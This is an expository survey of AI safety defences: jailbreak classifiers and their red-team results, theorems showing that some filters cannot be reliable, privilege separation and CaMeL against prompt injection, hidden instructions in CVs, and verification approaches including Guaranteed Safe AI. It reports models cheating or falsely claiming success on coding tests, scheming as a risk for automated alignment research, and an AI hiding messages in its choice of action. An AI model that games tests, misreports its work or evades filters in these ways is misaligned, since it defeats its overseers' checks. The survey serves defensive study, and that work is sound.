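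The first version, from 2025, used one classifier to read the user's request and another to read Claude's answer. In automated tests, it cut the share of successful attacks from 86% to 4.4%. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that this took 23.7% more computation. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, or about 19 extra refusals. According to Anthropic's summary, *Constitutional Classifiers*, this rise was not statistically significant.

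Some answers look harmless until somebody reads them alongside the request. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore describe a newer version that judges the two together, in two stages:

1. A probe checks every conversation. It is a very small classifier that reads numbers the model has already computed internally while writing, so it costs almost nothing to run.
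2. If the probe finds a conversation suspicious, a second stage combines the probe's score with the verdict of a separate language model and decides whether to block the answer.

Many false alarms are acceptable in the first stage because they only lead to a closer look. Combining the probe with the separate model improves the second stage because the two seemed to pick up different signals.

The newer version requires about 1% more computation. It flagged 0.05% of a month's traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, or about 500 in every million conversations. Anthropic describes these as refusals of harmless requests, but Cunningham and colleagues describe them as everything the filter flagged while running in the background without blocking anything. If some of the flagged requests were harmful, the rate of wrongful refusals is a little below 0.05%.

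Anthropic also invited people to attack the filters. It counted a weakness as serious if one method of attack got detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions. Testers found one serious weakness in the newer version in 198,000 attempts, and no method that worked on all eight questions. In a version of the earlier design, they had found 13 in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, testers would find an average of 3.7 in 198,000 attempts, and would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The result is therefore weak evidence that the newer filter is harder to defeat.

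Such results depend heavily on who does the testing. For an intermediate version, nobody in the official programme found a method that worked on all eight questions, but outside experts did, with a lot of effort and automated tools. More generally, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that most of twelve published defences failed against attackers who adapted to them.

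### What the impossibility theorems prove

These filters' hit rates were measured against particular attackers, so they don't give a bound that holds against every attacker. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models no efficient filter can provide such a bound. The proof assumes that the filter's builder doesn't trust the model. The builder can test prompts on it during development, but the filter can't inspect the model's workings once the filter is in use.

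Their main theorem is about filters that read prompts. Take any model M and any sufficiently varied source G of innocent prompts. Then there are a second model M′ and a source G′ of harmful prompts such that:

- Prompts from G′ lead M′ to produce almost the same harmful outputs that M would produce if someone asked it openly.
- M′ behaves exactly like M on nearly all innocent prompts.
- No filter that runs much faster than M′ can do more than slightly better than guessing when it tries to tell prompts from G′ and G apart.

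The third claim depends on the unproved cryptographic assumption that a certain time-lock puzzle is secure. A time-lock puzzle is a message that someone can seal quickly but nobody can open without a set amount of computation, even with many computers working at once.

Ball and colleagues prove three related theorems under different conditions.

| What the filter reads | Computing power of the filter | Cryptographic assumption | What else the theorem requires |
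|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Much less than the model's | The time-lock puzzle is secure | A model that responds to disguised prompts |
| Prompts | Any polynomial amount | One-way functions exist (easy to compute, hard to reverse) | A model that shares a secret key with the malicious user |
| Prompts | Any polynomial amount | Public-key encryption exists | A model with its own pair of public and secret keys |
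| Outputs | Can be more than the model's | The time-lock puzzle is secure | A kind of harm that is very hard to recognise |

Ball and colleagues' theorem about outputs assumes a function that assigns each output a level of harm, and neither the model nor the filter has access to it. They show that for any model with sufficiently varied outputs, there are a second model and a second harm function for which no efficient filter can distinguish the second model's harmful outputs from the original model's outputs. The second function agrees with the first on nearly everything the original model writes. Their example of harm that is hard to recognise is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering a company away from certain kinds of client. They also say that output filters are easy to build when harm is easy to recognise. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a filter must miss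 a plain set of instructions for a weapon.

The four theorems show that bad cases exist, but not that every model is one. Ball and colleagues accept that the models in their proofs may behave in a contrived way, but they answer that weaknesses that look artificial on paper have led to real losses. In 2016, thieves took more than $60 million from contracts on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network, by exploiting a flaw that had seemed purely theoretical. That is a good reason to take the theorems seriously, especially for a company that buys a model from a supplier it doesn't trust. However, the theorems give no estimate of how often a real filter on a real model will fail.

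The formal version of the main theorem covers only filters that run in fewer than about t^ε steps, where t is roughly the number of steps the model takes per token and ε is some number below 1. For large t, 1% of t is more than t^ε, so the formal version doesn't cover a filter that always uses 1% of the model's computation. The theorem also doesn't cover Anthropic's probe, because the probe reads the model's internal calculations. Falling outside the theorem doesn't prove that such filters work.

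The theorems also require variety, measured as entropy, which is the unpredictability of a choice in bits. A choice among eight options has at most 3 bits of entropy. In the theorem about outputs, the entropy has to grow with the size of the cryptographic puzzle, so the theorem doesn't apply to a system with only eight possible outputs. Ball and colleagues don't discuss this case, but it suggests a different approach, in which a person looks at every possible output in advance.

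### Eight meeting slots

Armstrong and O'Rorke proposed a restriction of this kind in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017). They worried that a powerful oracle, meaning an AI that only answers questions, might manipulate people through what it wrote. Their low-bandwidth oracle has to pick its answer from a short list, so it cannot write a persuasive message, though it can still pick a wrong answer.

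A choice from a list of k options conveys at most log₂ k bits of information. This limit can protect an AI agent from text written by strangers. Suppose an assistant arranges meetings by email, and the user has offered eight slots. In the assistant, one model, the reader, processes incoming emails but can't take any action. A second model, the actor, can use the calendar and send emails but never receives text written by strangers. The reader may pass the actor only a number from 1 to 8, and an ordinary program between them rejects anything else. Each email can therefore convey at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits to the actor.

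Suppose a hostile email tells the assistant to forward the user's whole calendar. Even if the email completely fools the reader, the reader can only pass on one of eight numbers, none of which means "forward the calendar". If it passes on 5, the actor books slot 5, and the user may end up with a meeting at the wrong time.

Before anyone uses the actor, the designer can also run it on each of the eight numbers. Nobody could do that with free text, because there are about 10^286 possible messages of 200 characters, even using only lower-case letters and spaces.

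This protection depends on the rest of the design. For example, if the actor can read the title of a meeting invitation, a stranger's text can reach it through the title. Three bits per email add up to 300 bits over a hundred emails, so it is safer for the actor to handle each email separately. Some information still flows out, because an assistant that declines a meeting on Tuesday at three reveals that the user is probably busy then.

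### Passing on data types instead of text

A prompt injection is a command hidden in material that an AI reads. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) tests a defence much like the two-model assistant. Privilege separation is an older idea from computer security, in which the part of a program that handles untrusted input has no power to do damage.

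Simon Willison's Dual LLM pattern, an earlier design from 2023, lets the actor handle the reader's results without seeing them. This works for an assistant that summarises emails, because the user can read the summary directly, but not when the actor has to make a decision based on what an email says. Jacob and colleagues instead let the reader pass on four types of data: whole numbers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list.

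They built three agents, each with and without this protection, and attacked them with prompt injections.

| Agent | Attacks that succeeded, unprotected | Attacks that succeeded, protected | Tasks completed, unprotected | Tasks completed, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 31.7% | 0% | 21.8% | 22.4% |
| Arranging meetings | 63.0% | 0% | 90.0% | 91.0% |
| Fixing software bugs | 98.9% | 0% | 68.3% | 45.0% |

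The completion rates come from runs without attacks. In the meeting tests, an attack counted as successful if the agent sent out private details from the user's calendar. The protected agent's reader turned emails into a list of one-hour slots. The week had 63 possible slots, so each slot in the list conveyed just under 6 bits. This restriction did not hinder the agent, because it needs only a list of times to arrange a meeting.

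In the shopping tests, the reader gave each product review two scores from 0 to 10, one for how favourable it was and one for its relevance. The actor saw the median of each score and the number of reviews. Using the median limits how far a single review can move the result. A dishonest reviewer can still praise a bad product, and Jacob and colleagues say their method doesn't prevent this kind of deception.

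Whole numbers also need a size limit, such as the 0 to 10 range for the scores, because a long enough number could encode a paragraph of text. Jacob and colleagues also limit how many values the reader can pass on at once, so that nobody can use them to spell out a message.

The bug-fixing agent completed about a third fewer tasks with the protection than without it. Its reader had to reduce each bug report to a category, the expected size of the repair, and a list of places in the code that might matter. In software with 4,096 files of 1,024 lines each, naming a file takes 12 bits, naming the first and last lines takes 10 bits each, and choosing one of the eight roles that a passage can have takes 3. Each place in the list is therefore described by 35 bits, about as much information as seven random letters. A programmer may learn far more from one sentence in which a user explains what they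 expected to happen. Jacob and colleagues needed considerable testing to find a format that worked even this well.

### Planning before reading

CaMeL, a design from 2025, lets free text pass through an agent but prevents it from changing what the agent does. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains that a planning model sees only the user's request and a description of the available tools, and writes a program to carry out the request. A second model handles untrusted text but has no tools. Suppose the user asks the agent to send Julie a summary of some meeting notes. The program finds the notes, has the second model summarise them and sends Julie the result. A hostile sentence in the notes might spoil the summary, but it can't add another recipient, because the planning model finished writing the program before the program opened the notes.

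The software that runs the program also tracks where each piece of data came from. A company can use this record to enforce further rules, such as a ban on emailing private data to people who aren't allowed to see it.

The guarantee is that untrusted data can't add an action to the plan, but the data can still affect which of the planned actions the agent takes. If the plan is to pay an invoice when it is overdue and file it otherwise, a forged date can trigger the payment. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering. In the meeting example, each of the eight slots is such a branch.

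Researchers tested CaMeL in systems where one agent passes work to others, using five models and 949 attack trials for each model and set-up. Without CaMeL, 12.9% of attacks succeeded on average. When each agent had its own CaMeL protection, 0.2% did. The remaining attacks succeeded because these protections didn't cover what passed between agents. An extended version keeps trusted instructions separate from untrusted data whenever one agent calls another, and no attack succeeded against it.

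With 949 trials per model, zero successful attacks is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, which suggests that the test attacks were not very strong. The case for CaMeL therefore rests mainly on its design, but its software doesn't fully implement that design, because it sometimes fails to track the indirect influence of untrusted data. Similarly, the proofs for the formally verified systems held, but the surrounding code had bugs.

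CaMeL also makes agents less useful. On 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance problems, giving each agent its own protection lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and the extended version lowered it by another 3.2 points. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the losses were 13.4 points and 0.85 points.

Most of the failures happened because the agent had to commit to a plan before it saw any data. Sometimes one agent asked for sensor readings from a particular period, another supplied readings from a nearby period, and the plan carried on with the wrong data. An ordinary agent could have noticed the mismatch and asked again. A stronger model may anticipate more of these problems when it writes the plan, which would explain why it loses less.

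### Separation compared with filtering

*ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) compares separation with filtering in software that screens job applications. Some applicants hide instructions to the AI in their CVs. A study Barach cites found such text in roughly 1% of about 200,000 real CVs. Barach's test set has 104 artificial CVs, 72 of which contain instructions to the AI.

The filters remove hidden text, convert disguised characters back to ordinary ones and delete phrases that look like commands. Separation means putting the CV between markers and telling the screener that everything between them is information about the applicant, never an instruction.

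| Protection | Attacks that changed the outcome |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| All filters, no separation | 16.7% |
| Separation, no filters | 0% |
| Both | 0% |

The zeros are much weaker evidence than they look because Barach didn't test a real language model. He wrote a program to stand in for one and built it to ignore any command between the markers, so separation couldn't fail. He acknowledges this and expects real models to follow such commands sometimes.

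Barach argues that the methods should still rank the same with real models, with separation ahead of filtering. That depends on how often a model obeys text between the markers. If it obeyed 20% of the time, separation alone would let through more attacks than the filters did, which was 16.7%. At that rate, using both would let through about 3.3%, provided that the model was no more likely to obey the commands the filters missed than the others.

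His separation is also weaker than that of Jacob and colleagues. In their agents, a program checks that the reader has passed on a permitted value, and the acting model never sees the stranger's text. In ResumeShield, the screener reads the whole CV, and only an instruction in the prompt tells it what to ignore.

Neither protection deals with an applicant who openly claims ten years of experience but has only two. The screener is supposed to consider work experience, so somebody has to check the claim with the former employer.

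### Narrow tasks and open questions

These designs work best when an agent has only a few things to do and needs little information from untrusted text. An assistant that schedules meetings, for example, needs at most a few facts from even the longest email, such as a proposed time, and can ignore the rest without doing its job any worse. Bug reports contain more useful information, which is why the bug-fixing agent's performance fell so much.

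Privilege separation and CaMeL also assume that the user is honest. They protect the user's request from interference by other people, so if the user asks for something harmful, CaMeL will plan it and carry it out. A developer worried about misuse by users has to restrict what the system can do, for example by giving the meeting assistant no tool for writing or running code.

Limiting what a system may output helps much less when the harmful content is the answer itself. A chemistry tutor's helpful and dangerous explanations would both be a few paragraphs of text, perhaps with an equation, so a rule about the form of the answer can't separate them. Limiting each answer to three bits would block dangerous instructions, but it would also keep the tutor from explaining anything.

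Some services can avoid this problem by choosing from answers that people have already approved. A hospital could have an AI read patients' questions and reply with one of 400 leaflets that its doctors have checked. Each reply conveys fewer than nine bits of information, and no question can produce instructions for a weapon, because no leaflet contains any. The AI may still send the wrong leaflet, which could matter a great deal to a patient, and it can't answer questions that no leaflet covers.

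A general chatbot has no such list, because people use it for questions that its developers never anticipated. The developers can remove tools that it doesn't need, but its answers have to remain free text. To keep harmful content out of those answers, the developers still depend on filters and on training the model to refuse.

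## What can be verified when nobody can write down what a correct answer is?

Someone who asks an AI whether a research result is sound, or whether a plan is safe, usually can't supply a test that every good answer passes and every bad one fails. Experts may read the answer and still disagree about it. A certificate shows that an answer meets a stated requirement, so it can't help until someone has stated the requirement.

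### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) borrow Leike's distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. A crisp task has clear criteria, and experts reliably agree on which answers are right, as they do for a mathematical proof. A fuzzy task has no clear criteria, though some fuzzy tasks are still easy to check. For example, it is hard to define exactly what a bus looks like, but people recognise one in a photograph, so an AI can learn to do the same from their answers.

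The difficult cases are fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Adding reviewers helps if their mistakes are unrelated, but it doesn't remove a bias they all share. In the nineteenth century, most physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether. They gave up the idea only after an experiment by Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. The delay in correcting this mistake did little harm.

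### How a safety assessment can be wrong without anyone noticing

Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, apply this distinction to a plan for having AI agents do alignment research:

1. Developers start with an agent that they have confirmed is not scheming, which means secretly pursuing a hidden goal.
2. The agent helps people study how to align its more capable successor.
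3. People and agents combine the evidence into an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the successor is not scheming.
4. If the estimate is good enough, the developers deploy the successor, which helps to assess the next agent.

People do a smaller share of the work with each generation. The plan would fail if the first agent were scheming, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that even agents with no hidden goals could produce a confident assessment that is badly wrong.

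The argument starts from the difficulty of measuring alignment. Developers can't safely give a very capable AI the chance to do serious harm and see whether it does, so they measure substitutes, such as how honestly it answers test questions, and judge what the results imply about its behaviour elsewhere. People make that judgement badly in ways they don't notice, and an agent trained on their approval learns to make the same mistakes. In most fields, a later failure would reveal the error, but here the failure might be the deployment of a dangerous AI.

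Reviewers can miss errors in an individual study. This happens with human research too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents' errors to be harder to spot. Training on human approval discourages only the errors that people notice. Agents also make mistakes that reviewers wouldn't think to look for. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under study that it is being tested. More capable agents may rely on arguments that no person can follow, and they may produce so much work that reviewers have to hurry.

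Models already misreport their work on hard tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Many such errors are still fairly easy to catch.

The overall assessment can also be wrong even when every study is right, because the people or agents who combine the studies may treat them as more independent than they are. Suppose ten studies each find a result that is twice as likely if the new agent is safe as if it is scheming. If we start from even odds and the results are independent, the odds that the agent is safe are 2^10 to 1, or 1,024 to 1, so the chance that it is scheming is about 0.1%.

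Now suppose that all ten studies rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave, that there is still a 10% chance the theory is false, and that the results mean nothing if it is. The chance of scheming is then

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 5%,

or about fifty times as high. Another hundred studies that relied on the same theory would leave it at about 5%. AI agents make this problem worse because copies of one model share their training and are likely to share its blind spots.

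Bowkis and colleagues discuss two ways to train agents for such judgements and consider both unsolved. Developers could train an agent on a related task with known answers, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests, and hope that it also learns to design better tests. But if those tests measure honesty badly, the agent learns to predict the results of bad tests. Developers could instead split a judgement into parts that people can assess more reliably, as debate does. Some of those parts will still be matters of judgement, and existing methods do not recombine probabilities well when they depend on one another.

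One way to test a verification method is to try it on questions that an expert can answer easily but a non-expert can't. Researchers can then use the expert's answer to check whether the method helps the non-expert.

### Comparison with ordinary science

Carlsmith (2025) took a more hopeful view a year earlier in *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* He argues that much alignment research consists of experiments and resembles normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Conceptual research worries him more, because people can evaluate it only by thinking about it, which is a weaker check. He expects automated experimental work to help a great deal even with conceptual research.

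Bowkis and colleagues' argument gives two reasons to doubt this. Experiments that look crisp involve many small judgements, such as which behaviours to look for and how to interpret what a model did. Science's good record also depends on people surviving their mistakes and finding them later. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* makes the related point that feedback is often either direct or safe, but not both. Letting an AI act without restrictions would be the most direct test of what it does, and also the most dangerous.

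Much depends on whether the important failures of a training method show up in weaker models first. Researchers can correct those failures in the ordinary way, but not failures that appear only in an AI capable enough to hide them. Bowkis and colleagues give good reasons to expect unnoticed errors but don't estimate how common they would be, and they support their comparison with human research by argument rather than measurement.

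### Two tests of AI researchers

Two findings from 2026 seem to show that AI agents do research well when a program can score the result and badly when it can't. In the more successful case, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to reduce ten known faults in language models, including deception, flattery and reward hacking. Their paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, describes work done in a fellowship programme at Anthropic.

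For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, applied it to a small model for about 30 minutes, received a score and tried again. The score came from three to five benchmarks. On each one, it measured how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score).

A model that went from 0.6 to 0.8 therefore scored 0.5. Chen and colleagues combined these scores with a geometric mean, so a method that failed to improve on even one benchmark scored zero overall. They also disqualified methods that made the model significantly worse at general tasks.

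For all ten faults, the highest-scoring method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. When agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to new tests, so a score was useful only when it combined several different measures of the fault.

Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers also proposed ideas for seven of the faults, and the best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the safety researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the AI result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

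In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave the questions behind two unpublished research papers to agents built on the same model. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results.

The two studies differ in too many ways to show that scoring explains the gap. One covered ten problems and the other only two. Chen and colleagues' agents could discard dozens of failures and keep the best attempt. People had already chosen the faults, benchmarks and rules, which is a large part of research. To succeed, a training method only had to improve on an untrained model, while an answer to an open question had to convince experts. Those experts had worked on the same questions and may have preferred answers like their own. A fairer test would give agents the same question with and without a score.

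Chen and colleagues cite Bowkis and colleagues to explain why their task is comparatively safe to automate: methods are judged by benchmark results rather than by a fallible person. But a language model grades the answers in some of their benchmarks, and it can be wrong too. Someone still has to judge whether a model that does better on tests of deception would be honest in situations the tests don't cover.

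### Guaranteed Safe AI

The most ambitious response is to write down mathematically what "safe" means and how the world works, and then require a proof that the AI meets that definition. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) call for this because testing can't rule out failures that the testers didn't find. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of engineering later reduced the rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

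"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" proposes an approach with three components. A world model predicts the possible consequences of the AI's actions. A safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that, if the world model is right, the AI or one of its outputs meets the specification. An ordinary program specification usually covers only inputs and outputs, but one that uses a world model can also cover consequences.

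Suppose an AI that manages an electricity grid proposes to move 20 megawatts (MW) onto a power line for the next 15 minutes.

1. According to the world model, the line will carry between 60 and 75 MW without the transfer, depending on demand.
2. The safety specification forbids any load above 100 MW on that line.
3. The verifier adds 20 MW to both ends of the range. The line will carry between 80 and 95 MW, so the action is safe for every level of demand that the model allows.
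4. The verifier issues a proof, and the transfer goes ahead.

If the AI had proposed transferring 30 MW, the load could have reached 105 MW. The verifier would have rejected the transfer, even though it would have been harmless if demand had stayed low.

Guarantees can vary in strength. A verifier might prove that an overload can never happen, or only that its chance is at most 1%. An even weaker guarantee is an estimate that would approach the right answer with enough computing power but may be wrong at any given moment.

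The guarantee can also account for the chance that the model is wrong. If the chance of a modelling error is at most ε at each step, a proof covering n steps guarantees safety with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε = 0.1%, this lower bound is 99.9% for a single 15-minute step and about 91% for a full day of 96 steps.

The AI might also hide a message in its choice of a safe action, for example by choosing 17.3 MW instead of 17.4. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests requiring a proof that the proposed solution is the only correct one. The AI could then only give that solution or decline to answer, which conveys at most one bit.

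### Objections to Guaranteed Safe AI

The proof applies to a model of the world, which may not match the world itself. Andrew Dickson, a critic whom the response quotes at length, gives the example of the Perseverance Mars lander. Its guarantee covered the onboard software but not the landing, which a faulty transistor could still have ruined.

Defenders answer that a model can be imprecise without being wrong. The grid model gives a range for demand, and the proof holds as long as demand stays within it. Sensors can also detect when the model is wrong, for example if the line is already carrying 80 MW before the transfer, and a simpler backup controller can then take over. In one such design, the verifier only has to prove that the backup could still bring the system to safety from any state the AI could put it in during the next few steps.

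These precautions work for quantities that somebody thought to model and measure. They can also make the system useless. If the engineers were so unsure of demand that they allowed for anything from 0 to 100 MW, the verifier would reject every transfer onto the line.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that an AI could pose a serious danger only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, and they infer that sufficiently accurate models of the world must then be possible. But people might not be able to read such a model. The researchers accept that a model of human behaviour may have to sacrifice either accuracy or readability, and suggest having the verifier allow for a set of possible human actions.

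Harm is much harder to define than an overloaded line. Dalrymple and colleagues use the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who receives it, and people disagree about what counts as harm. A simpler measure may work in ordinary cases but fail once an AI optimises for it.

In their published response, proponents of verification by design suggest defining unsafe conditions for one setting at a time and leaving the rest out. They accept that the method isn't promising for chatbots, but recommend it for electrical grids and supply chains. They also propose a deliberately crude test for dangerous viruses, which would reject any virus whose proteins might let it enter human cells. That test would also reject some useful gene therapies. It wouldn't cover a virus that destroys crops unless somebody thought to add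 a rule for it, and such an omission is a form of misformalisation.

Critics also doubt that the method can scale. Formal verification has always taken a lot of expert work, and Dickson argues that AI helps mostly with proofs, while the hardest parts are the model and the specification. Supporters reply that AI assistants can draft models for experts to audit and can search for cases where a specification gives a surprising result.

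AI provers have improved a great deal since then, which supports the defenders on proofs. The evidence on specifications is weaker. In the experiments on verified software, AI systems did much worse when they also had to write the specification. People would have to catch faulty specifications by reading them, and a world model for a national grid could be very long.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

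The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on this approach since mid-2024. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build support for deploying powerful AI only behind a verifying "gatekeeper". In *Safeguarded AI*, a revised plan from May 2026, Ammann says ARIA changed course because AI has advanced faster than it expected and an early international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

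ARIA has therefore moved £18 million from training AI models to building software tools. The programme now aims to produce an open-source toolkit that large numbers of AI agents can use to write formal models, specifications and proofs. The toolkit includes a common mathematical language for different kinds of system, a database that accepts a theorem only with a valid proof, and ways for people to inspect the specifications and assumptions. A separate part of the programme funds applications, starting with cybersecurity and later extending to areas such as energy and medical devices.

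The programme ends in late 2027. By May 2026, ARIA had committed all the money for tools but still had some left to allocate for applications. Ammann describes what the programme should produce but lists no finished tools or verified systems from it so far. Her main evidence that the approach can work comes from an earlier American programme, in which verified software, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks on real machines such as a crewed helicopter.

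The new focus on software suits the evidence better, since software already has a precise description and needs less of a world model. But it leaves much of the original problem for later, because proving that an AI's economic plan is safe is much harder than proving that a program has no exploitable bugs.

### The cost of checking and the cost of specifying

Catalini and colleagues set two conditions for safely handing a task to AI. Automating the task must cost less than paying a person to do it, and checking the result must cost less than the available budget. In their model, the cost of checking is

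(reviewer's wage × time until the outcome is known) / reviewer's experience.

A compiler reports some errors in milliseconds, but an investment may take years to succeed or fail, and somebody bears the risk until then. Experienced reviewers can often predict the outcome sooner, but they are paid more. If a reviewer with twice the experience takes half as long to check but earns three times the wage, checking costs 50% more.

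The two conditions divide work into four zones. The examples here are illustrations.

| | Checking fits the budget | Checking costs too much |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone: converting a file to another format | Runaway Risk Zone: writing a ten-year investment plan |
| **Hard to automate** | Human Artisan Zone: repairing an antique clock | Pure Tacit Zone: making peace between two feuding families |

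Catalini and colleagues expect more tasks to enter the Runaway Risk Zone as automation gets cheaper. In this zone, a company can save money by using output that nobody has verified. They recommend making companies liable for the resulting damage, because a company may otherwise keep the savings while other people suffer the harm. A cheap check isn't enough to put a task in the safe zone, because a check that misses most errors doesn't verify the result.

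Even if checking took no effort, a person would still have to tell the AI what to do, because rejecting a wrong answer doesn't necessarily reveal what the person wants. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) models a task as a series of E decisions. The AI can guess what the person wants in most of them, but a fraction ν are new, and the person has to specify those. The effort this takes is about ν × E, so a task twice as long takes twice the effort to specify.

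In Liang's simulations, each new decision takes one unit of effort to specify. When 30% of decisions are new, a person working with an ordinary AI spends about 0.84 units per decision in total, including checking and corrections. A more capable AI reduces this to 0.36. Specification takes 0.30 units in both cases, so its share of the person's effort rises from about 36% to 83%.

The simulations follow from the assumptions and don't test them. Liang acknowledges that specification could take much less effort if the AI learned a person's preferences during the task. In another formula, Liang assumes that an AI with a perfect automatic check can resolve 80% of the new decisions by trial and error, which would leave much less for the person to specify. But an automatic check can judge a new decision only if somebody has already specified what counts as right, so a company may have paid a great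 deal to write a check that it can run for free.

### A policy memo

Most professional work combines parts that a program can check with parts that depend on judgement. Suppose a town council asks an AI whether to make buses free for people under 18, and the AI writes a memo in favour. The town has 12,000 residents under 18, who each pay for an average of 60 trips a year at €1.50 a trip. Free travel would therefore cost €1.38 million a year, made up of €1.08 million in lost fares and €300,000 for extra buses. The memo also quotes a report from another town, where car trips to school fell by 9% after a similar change.

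The council can ask for the memo in a form that makes much of this easy to check.

| Part of the memo | Evidence the AI must supply | What a program can confirm | What still needs judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 residents under 18 | A link to the entry in the census | The number matches | Whether the census is recent enough |
| "Car trips to school fell by 9%" | The exact passage in the report | The words appear there | Whether free buses caused the fall |
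| A cost of €1.38 million | A spreadsheet with every input | The arithmetic is right | Whether young people would need still more buses |
| "The council should adopt the scheme" | The reasons and the assumptions behind them | Each reason refers to a listed source | Whether the reasons justify the cost |

A genuine quotation can still mislead. For example, petrol prices in the other town might have risen by a quarter in the same year, which would explain some of the fall in car trips. The council could require the AI to include the surrounding paragraphs, but someone would still have to read them and notice the problem. If the memo cites three reports for the 9% figure, the reader also has to check whether all three used the same survey. If they did, treating them as independent would repeat, on a small scale, the mistake that Bowkis and colleagues fear in safety assessments.

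The AI can make the remaining judgement easier by showing how the recommendation depends on it. If parents in the town make two million school trips by car each year, a 9% fall would remove 180,000 of them, at a cost of about €7.70 each. If the true effect were 4%, the cost would be €17.25 each. A program can check both calculations. The councillors can then discuss which effect is more likely and how much removing a car trip is worth to the town.

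The councillors may disagree about that even if they accept every figure. One may care most about traffic and another about teenagers who can't afford to travel, and the cost per car trip leaves out the second concern. If the council wrote a rule that gave each benefit a price, a program could check whether the recommendation follows from the rule, but the councillors would still have to choose the prices.

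The memo may also leave out something important, such as a shortage of bus drivers. A program can check every statement in the memo and still miss the omission. The council could ask bus operators, or a second AI, to look for omissions, but if they found none, the memo could still be incomplete.
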